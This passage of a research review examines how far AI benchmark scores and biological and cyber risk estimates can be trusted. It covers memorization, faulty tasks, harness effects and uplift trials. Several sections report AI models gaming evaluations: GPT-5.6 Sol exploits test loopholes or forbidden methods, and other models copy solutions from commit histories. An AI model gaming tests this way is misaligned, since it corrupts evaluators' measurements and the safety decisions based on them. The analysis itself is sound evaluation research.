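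OpenAI thinks the models had seen some of the answers in training. In one of the problems GPT-5.2 solved, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software added that parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this.

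This is good evidence that the models have memorized some of the benchmark. OpenAI goes further and concludes that score gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, but doesn't estimate how much of the six-point gain came from memorization.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that advice later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Over eight months, the share of the 731 public tasks that frontier models passed had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%.

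This time, OpenAI screened the whole public set. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents that could access the code and run the tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 faulty tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 faulty, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

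The two reviews overlapped in 74% of cases on the kinds of fault that the agents identified. This figure doesn't measure agreement on whether a task was faulty at all. The reviews weren't fully independent, since the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view. Both reviews also began with the same 286 tasks, so neither could find a faulty task that the filter had missed.

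*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because the description or code was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. This looks lower than OpenAI's estimate, but OpenAI also counted tests that are too lenient. The engineers chose leniency as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to 24.7% and 23.3%, close to the top of the independent audit's range.

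A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for such a faulty benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are faulty, a model that solves every sound task and no faulty one scores 70%. The other 10.3 points must come from faulty tasks, so the model passed at least a third of them (10.3/30 = 34%). That minimum is 28% with the agents' count of faulty tasks and 42% with the engineers'. If 30% of the tasks are faulty and the model solved only 90% of the sound ones, it must have passed 58% of the faulty ones.

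Lenient tests explain only some of these passes. Even if the model passed every task with lenient tests, it must also have passed at least 15% of the other faulty tasks by the agents' count, or 20% by the engineers' count. Most of these other tasks have tests or descriptions that should make many correct solutions fail.

This doesn't prove that the models cheated, because OpenAI's label covers unfair tasks as well as impossible ones, and a model familiar with a project's conventions may guess what a hidden test requires. But the model may also have memorized the answer or found it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Memorization is perhaps less important here than on SWE-bench Verified,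 since in February OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of it on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. Re-running the models without access to the commit histories would show how much copying affects scores.

### How accurate are AI auditors?

Epoch and OpenAI both relied on AI to find faults, but AI auditors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues provide the best measurements of how often this happens. They had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major problems, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The rate ranged from 13.2% for maths benchmarks to 42.2% for AI safety and alignment benchmarks.

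People then checked 56 of the major findings, drawn from 12 leading benchmarks. They judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. If 73% of all major findings were correct and each flagged task had one finding, about 19% of all tasks would have a major problem. The true figure could be higher, because many tasks had several findings and a task has a major problem if even one of them is correct.

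The auditor also misses issues. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, had independently proposed fixes for 21 issues, and the auditor (running on an earlier Claude model) found 14 of them. It misses more when it can't see records of AI systems attempting the tasks. From the task files alone, it found on average 53% of the major issues it found when it could also see those records.

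When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks with reported issues, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some of that rise could have other causes, since removing hard tasks raises scores even if nothing is wrong with them, and an auditor who sees that every model failed a task may be quicker to call it unfair. Wang and colleagues tested for this second effect and argue that failed attempts don't explain the extra findings. OpenAI's filter also used the models' attempts, so the same concern applies to its SWE-bench Pro audit. Repairing faulty items, as Epoch did with most of its 147, avoids discarding hard tasks but takes more effort, since someone has to work out the right answer.

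### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR looked for the opposite error, in which a patch passes its tests but isn't good enough to use. In a small first study, *Research Update* (2025), METR staff reviewed 15 AI-written patches by hand. They estimated that the patches that passed the tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of work before a project could accept them. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to write their own versions of the 15 patches.

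In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches.

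METR uses that 68% to adjust for noise in the maintainers' decisions, dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose patches get merged 34% of the time therefore receives a score of 50%. On this scale, models score 24.2 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than they do with the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that all of the human patches deserved to be merged, that maintainers reject good AI patches exactly as often as good human ones, and that they never accept bad patches. If they do accept some bad ones, the adjusted AI scores are too high. If they recognized some of the human patches, the 68% is inflated and the AI scores are too low. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval is roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the model in the example anywhere from 62% down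 to 42%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Still, the adjustment can only shrink the gap between maintainer scores and test scores, and even with a baseline of 55%, the models' maintainer scores would be well below their test scores.

METR treats every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. That seems risky on a benchmark where OpenAI had just found 82 problems whose tests were faulty. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch on only one issue. Correcting for that rate made little difference to METR's results. But METR didn't choose those patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. OpenAI's and METR's findings can both be right, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also have real bugs. But METR's main analysis can only lower scores, and OpenAI's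 audit of SWE-bench Verified could only raise them. A complete audit would re-check a random sample of both passes and failures.

Whether the gap is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and the tests missed these failures. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's style. METR doesn't claim that AI systems are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

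METR also converted the results into time horizons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. The ratio is more informative than the minutes because annotators guessed the human times for SWE-bench and put about 90% of the tasks at under an hour, which leaves few long tasks to fit a curve to. A sixfold difference is 2.6 doublings, or between ten and eleven months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. This difference may not carry over to METR's main suite, which has different tasks and graders.

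### Levels, rankings and trends

The audits of FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and maintainers' decisions all changed scores substantially, and the faults in SWE-bench Pro leave a wide range of possible corrected scores. The evidence on rankings is mixed. The order of models on FrontierMath stayed similar, probably because faulty problems had lowered all the leading models' scores. But Wang and colleagues report that removing flagged tasks changes rankings. According to a 2025 Stanford report on work by Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues, benchmark errors can also place weaker models above better ones.

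METR's time horizons show what this can look like:

| Model | 50% horizon, automatic tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. The tests don't measure code quality, and METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in this respect than the Anthropic models' code. Differences of two or three minutes are too small to establish an exact ranking, but GPT-5's lead over the older Claude models depends on the grader.

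Trends are harder to estimate. By METR's adjusted scores, models improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when judged by maintainers than when judged by automatic tests. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. For scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the difference is reversed. The comparison of time horizons is even less certain. The doubling time could be anywhere from 158 months shorter under the tests than under maintainer review to 2 months longer. METR calls the evidence for a slower trend weak, which is about right.

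The rapid rise in SWE-bench Pro scores remains after allowing for the faulty tasks found in the audit. With 30% of tasks faulty, the early score of 23.3% means that the best model solved at most 33% of the sound tasks, and the later score of 80.3% means that the best model by then solved at least 72% of them. The share more than doubled in eight months, even under the least favourable assumptions about the faulty tasks. Copied solutions cast more doubt on this trend than faulty tests do, because models can copy solutions to sound tasks too.

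The faulty problems in FrontierMath probably made recent progress look slower than it was, at least in percentage points. If models always failed the faulty 42% of problems, a rise from 10% to 90% on the sound problems would have appeared as a rise from about 6% to 52% on the full benchmark.

OpenAI uses benchmark results in deployment and safety decisions. For those decisions, tests that reject correct work are more dangerous than tests that accept incorrect work, because they could make a model appear to be below a safety threshold it has crossed. Tests that are too lenient are the greater risk for an employer deciding whether to merge AI-written code without review.

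## How much do test settings and cheating change a score?

Even when a benchmark's questions and graders are sound, one model can get several different scores on it, all of which may be defensible. The software around the model can change a score by tens of percentage points. One OpenAI model had a time horizon of either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how testers counted the runs in which it cheated.

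### Prompts, harnesses and providers

GPQA Diamond is among the simplest benchmarks, with 198 science questions that have four possible answers each. Even so, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that four popular programs for running such tests used four different prompts. Their default temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

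Those six points are about 12 questions. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Epoch saw variation of this size even when the setup stayed the same. A developer who tried several settings and published only the best result could therefore gain a few points by luck. This doesn't seem to be a big problem on this benchmark, since Epoch found that developers' own scores match independent runs.

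The harness matters much more when a model has to use tools. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, the top score on that benchmark had risen by only six points in the six months before OpenAI audited it. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading commercial product, such as Claude Code, for measuring how much a model can do. Tuning the harness separately for each model makes models harder to compare and risks fitting the harness to the test.

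Testers usually reach a model over the internet through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between APIs on tau-bench, a test in which a model deals with simulated customers.

Many companies run copies of downloadable models and sell access to them. In Epoch's tests on GPQA Diamond, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some of these providers and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder. The scores differed because some providers refused requests when there were too many, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. With gpt-oss, the service relaying Epoch's requests to one provider did not pass on the correct level of reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

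When Epoch compared providers, it retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. If GLM-4.6 would otherwise have scored 80%, and such failures were the only reason it scored below 40%, they must have spoiled more than half of its answers. For the scores it publishes, Epoch normally makes sure that no such errors remain. A less careful tester will underestimate new models in particular, because providers take time to fix their bugs. This could make downloadable models seem further behind than they are.

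Some tasks don't run. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. Suppose a model passes 334 of the 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 would be between 66.8%, if it failed all of the missing 23, and 71.4%, if it passed them all. That 4.6-point range is wide enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

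### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The clearest example of a harness changing a headline figure comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and goal by trial and error. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it fits in the model's working memory.

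| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter but affects it a lot with the standard harness. There, Astra oddly scores twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. Perhaps it writes more of its reasoning in its notes when it can't reason privately, but that is a guess.

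The standard score measures how well a model does through the same minimal interface as every other model. ARC Prize therefore treats it as the score for comparing models, and also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well Astra does with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. This setup is closer to what a customer gets.

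OpenAI had made the case against the standard harness two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, then a recent OpenAI model, had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI says it trains and deploys its models with these settings.

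OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and it ran this test itself on public games. But ARC Prize's later results for Astra show the same effect on unpublished games, so the effect is real. It is still unclear whether the standard harness is equally fair to all models. The same rule can lower scores more for models that rely on their hidden reasoning than for models that don't, and neither ARC Prize's report nor OpenAI's compares other companies' models in the two kinds of harness.

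Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official score of 7.8%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and admitted having made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%. It still leads Sol by 55 points, and the other 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain come from changing the harness.

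The choice of human standard can also change how a score looks. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, and Sol's 38.3% looks poor if that is taken to mean a human score of 100%. It looks fairly close to the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester would score on the public games. OpenAI's estimate is below 100% because many people need more actions than the baseline or don't finish.

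### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR believes that the prompts in the test harness and the exact wording of the tasks can also influence how often a model cheats. It counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In June, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

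Because there was so much cheating, METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three rows use the same runs, except that METR discards some in the second. Going from 11.3 hours to 71 takes 2.7 doublings, and reaching 270 takes 4.6. If horizons double every four months, the choice of rule shifts the estimate by 11 to 18 months of progress. It also changes how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put it far above Opus 4.6.

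Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Suppose a system can honestly pass a task in two of six runs, or 33%, but cheats in three of the six. In one scenario, it cheats only when it is stuck, so none of the cheating runs would have passed honestly. In the other, it takes any shortcut it notices, and one of the three would have passed honestly.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Pass rate if it cheats only when stuck | Pass rate if it takes any shortcut |
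|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Discard | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Count as successes | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Counting runs where the system cheated as failures is correct if it couldn't have solved the task honestly in those runs. Otherwise, this underestimates the system's ability. Discarding those runs is correct if, without cheating, the system would have done as well in them as in the rest. If it tends to cheat when it is stuck, discarding them removes mostly runs it would have failed and makes it look too capable.

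Discarding runs can also remove whole tasks. If a system cheats in all six runs of a task, evaluators have no runs left from which to judge whether it could have done the task properly. Discarding Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about its horizon. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The estimate then depends heavily on extending the curve from shorter tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

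Counting cheating as success assumes that the system could have passed honestly every time it cheated, because the human times on METR's scale are for doing the tasks as intended. A shortcut through a 16-hour task may take a person ten minutes, so passing that way doesn't demonstrate 16 hours' worth of ability. Finding a loophole is arguably a skill too, and an important one for anyone worried about what AI systems might do to computer security, but the human times don't measure how hard it is.

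METR's standard rule seems the best of the three for most purposes, since a result obtained by cheating is of little use to anyone who wanted the work done. But the resulting figure is a lower bound on honest ability only if the reviewers catch all the cheating, because any run they miss counts as a success. Detection partly depends on seeing how the model reasons. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating, and OpenAI also gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning. If another developer withheld its model's reasoning, METR might miss more cheating, and that model could appear stronger.

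METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. They depend heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating. The middle one lacks data for important tasks, and the highest is far beyond the range in which the suite gives reliable results. METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based its view of Sol's capabilities on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI. That conclusion may well be right, but the trend is weak evidence for it, because Sol could be an exception to the trend.

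A better remedy would be to close the loopholes, make the rules explicit and rerun the affected tasks. Testers could then observe what Sol does without the loopholes instead of assuming it, though only for the loopholes they know about.

### Prior exposure to the test

A model can also pass undeservedly without breaking any rules if it saw the question or the answer beforehand. Prior exposure, like a faulty answer key, is a problem with the inputs. The grader can't detect it because the model's answer is correct.

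Exposure during the test is the easiest kind to find. Epoch AI warns that a model with web access may come across the original dataset or a site that has copied part of it. If testers log the pages the model opens, they can identify the affected runs, block those pages and rerun them. They have to keep updating the list of blocked sites because new copies keep appearing.

Exposure in training is harder to detect, and rerunning the test can't undo it. OpenAI got models to reproduce the original fixes from SWE-bench Verified, which is strong evidence that the models had seen them. But failure to reproduce an answer is only weak evidence that a model hasn't seen it, since a model may learn something useful from a text without being able to recite it. Developers can search their training data for copies of the test, but outsiders usually can't check the result.

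Auditors can also compare scores on public and private items. Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games with the official harness and 7.8% on the private games used for its official score. The gap could come from exposure to the public games in training, or the public games could be easier. To separate these effects, an auditor could test an older model whose training ended before the public items appeared. Suppose the older model scores 50% on the public items and 40% on the private ones, while the new model scores 80% and 60%. The older model never saw the public items, so its 10-point gap reflects only difficulty. If difficulty affects both models equally, the other 10 points of the new model's gap come from exposure, and its corrected public score is 70%.

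An auditor who knows which items a model has seen can at least set limits on its real score. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 items, or 80%, and shows signs of having memorized 75, of which it passes 70. Its real score is 66% (330 of 500) if it could have solved none of those 70 on its own, and 80% if it could have solved them all. Dropping all 75 items gives 330 of 425, or 78%, which is a fair estimate if they were about as hard as the rest. Dropping only the 70 that the model passed would make the estimate too low.

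These limits cover only the exposure that the auditor has found, so preventing exposure is more reliable. For example, when METR tests downloadable models on its private tasks, it uses only providers that agree not to retain the data.

### What a report must state

A score published without its test settings is hard to check, even when the benchmark is public. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* finds that in the table of SWE-bench Verified scores Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6, only the figures for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are comparable with each other. It also finds that Anthropic switched between averages of 5 and 10 trials on GPQA, and that OpenAI went from 64 attempts to 8 on AIME, a mathematics competition.

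The first change affects only the amount of noise, but the second can change the score itself because OpenAI used majority voting, in which the model answers many times and is graded on its most common answer. Suppose a model chooses the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Its majority answer will be right about 71% of the time with 7 attempts and about 95% of the time with 63.

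To let someone else recompute a score, a report needs to state:

- the exact version of the model, the provider and API, and the date of the test
- the prompts, temperature, reasoning effort, and limits on tokens and time
- the version of the harness, its tools and web access, and what it does with earlier reasoning and old messages
- the version of the benchmark, and which tasks the testers left out and why
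- the number of runs per task, and whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best attempt
- the grader, including the version and prompt of any model used for grading
- how the testers treated technical errors, cut-off answers, cheating and suspected exposure, with the number of runs affected

Epoch AI publishes its test settings, which helps readers interpret its scores. It states that it uses each model's default temperature and an empty system prompt, and that it reaches OpenAI's models through the Chat Completions API. OpenAI calls that API outdated and has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API, so Epoch's score for an OpenAI model might be slightly lower than OpenAI's own. Epoch also stores the prompt, response and score for every question, so others can apply a different scoring rule without paying to run the model again.

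## What has re-examination shown about estimates of biological and cyber risk?

A benchmark score describes how an AI system did on a test. A risk estimate describes how much harm the system could lead to, which also depends on what people do with it. In its simplest form it is a product:

harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Studies of biological and cyber risk mostly measure AI's effect on the middle term. This effect, called uplift, is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The other two terms are usually assumptions. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack and 1% succeed. A 1.4-fold uplift raises the number of successes from 1 to 1.4. If AI also leads ten times as many people to try, the number of successes rises to 14, and an uplift trial would miss most of that increase.

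Developers often report only whether a model has reached a threshold, such as giving novices meaningful help. That turns an uncertain ratio into a yes or no, and the answer can depend as much on the rule for handling uncertainty as on the measurement.

### Nine completions among 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what was then the largest public randomized trial of biological uplift, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using non-pathogenic stand-ins. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

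In the AI group, four people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With two more completions, the AI group would have been ahead.

When planning the trial, the researchers expected much higher success rates of 18.8% without AI (about 14 people) and 40.4% with it (about 31). With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to pass the trial's significance test. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with either a large decrease or a large increase in success.

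Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence of three tasks, they estimated a ratio of only 1.32. This is lower than the 2.9 obtained by cubing 1.42, perhaps partly because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others.

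People with AI also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over to later steps.

The trial makes a fivefold or tenfold average uplift very unlikely for these novices, tasks and models, but it doesn't show that the uplift was zero. It excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it didn't test experts, teams or later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of worst-case risk, although the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

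By contrast, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Both results can be right, because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. But using 5 instead of 1.4 in the formula above would count every good plan as a successful attempt.

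### The correction that decided the GPT-4 study

Two years earlier, a dispute over biological uplift had depended on one statistical choice. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, who answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists among them had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this a mild uplift that was not statistically significant.

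That verdict depended on a Bonferroni correction. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the 5% level should expect about one false positive even if there is no real effect. The correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for biologists and students, which makes 50 comparisons. Correcting for all of them would lower the threshold for each result to 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that total accuracy, tested alone and without the correction, would have shown a significant difference.

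Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the study should not have used the correction. It is meant for researchers who search through many comparisons for a significant result, whereas this study had one obvious question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He added that with only 25 people in each group, failing to find a significant effect doesn't show that there is none.

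Marcus is right about the second point and largely right about the first, but he overstates some of the evidence. He notes that on each of the five tasks, more biologists with GPT-4 than without it reached a high score, and compares this to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. The same people did all five tasks, though, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on all of them. On one task, 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the high score, against 1 of 25 without it. Marcus reads this as a fourfold improvement, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about one time in six.

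A study can avoid most of this argument by naming its main outcome in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, but they did not correct their secondary outcomes for multiple comparisons. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 without it (P = 0.025). Correcting for the four secondary tasks would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and the result would no longer be significant.

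### A null result that expired

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a similar hacking trial at the research institute RAND for AISI, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, half of them with AI, attempted three simulated attacks. Most of the estimated uplifts weren't statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for more technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so on those the trial had the same problem as the biology trial.

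Four weeks after publishing that result, RAND published a very different one. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, running Anthropic models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and very little human help.

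The second study had no control group and didn't measure uplift, so it doesn't contradict the first. But in the first study people asked a chatbot for advice and then did the work, while in the second the agent did nearly all of it. Anyone who used the 2025 trial to estimate risk in mid-2026 would have badly underestimated what a novice could do. People still have to do laboratory work by hand, so the biology trial may stay relevant for longer.

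### The EVMbench audit

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit serious vulnerabilities in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed EVMbench two weeks later.

The first problem was that models had probably already seen some of the audit reports that contain the answers. EVMbench blocks web access during the test, but most of its vulnerabilities come from public audits in 2024 and 2025, and the best models' training data ended between May and August 2025. OpenZeppelin doesn't estimate how much this exposure raised their scores. The exposure could also exaggerate the trend, since newer models have had the chance to see more of the reports.

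OpenZeppelin then checked some of the audits dated after August 2025, the ones models were least likely to have seen. It found four vulnerabilities labelled high severity that it says nobody could exploit. One supposedly lets an attacker drain deposits by pushing a subtraction below zero, but the contract's programming language automatically cancels any transaction in which that happens. An agent that correctly ignores this supposed vulnerability loses credit.

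OpenZeppelin says four such items are enough to reorder a leaderboard. It counts 120 vulnerabilities in EVMbench, so four are 3.3%. If each item counts equally, a detection score of 50% would mean a true score between 48.3% and 51.7% on the valid items. That could reverse the ranking of two closely matched agents, but it wouldn't change anyone's view of the risk. The full error rate may be higher, because OpenZeppelin reviewed only part of the set.

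OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports 117 vulnerabilities. Even if OpenAI removed items after the audit, a drop of three doesn't match the four that OpenZeppelin rejected. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest, since it sells audits and was preparing its own AI security tools, but its technical arguments are specific enough for an independent expert to check.

### AISI's doubling time

The most influential cyber estimate may be the trend in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes to eight hours would take 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since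 exceeded both trends.

AISI presented the revision as a result of faster progress, not as the correction of a mistake. But the February trend starts in late 2024, and AISI gives no starting date for the November trend. If the November trend covered a longer period, the different starting date could explain part of the change. The choice of starting date also makes a large difference to METR's doubling time.

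The human completion times are a more serious worry. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. If all the times are twice as long as they should be, the doubling time stays the same and every forecast date moves 4.7 months later. But the six tasks of eight hours or more have only a few human timings. If the times for short tasks are accurate but the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, the 4.9 doublings shrink to 3.9, and the doubling time rises from 4.7 months to 5.9. Leaving out any single model has a smaller effect, giving a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

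AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which lowers measured capability and probably makes progress look slower. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that newer models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. Cheating could make progress look faster than it is, if newer models cheat more often and some of those passes count. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

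If AISI removed the token limit, the latest models would pass so many tasks that it couldn't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI needs longer tasks to tell whether the model belongs to a new, faster trend.

Some comparisons between models give the same result when the token budget changes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens, and GLM-5.2 still matched the same models.

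Other researchers find similar doubling times but very different time horizons. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) cites an earlier estimate of a five-month doubling time and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. The human times relied heavily on AI assistance instead of timed professionals. In comments on the original study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), Peters agrees that using contest times as a guide may have made the horizons too short. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional experts. The study puts the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months and the 50% horizon of early-2026 models at about three hours. Combining Peters's six minutes with Lyptus's three hours would give a doubling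 time of roughly a month and a half, far shorter than either study found.

### Which mistake costs more?

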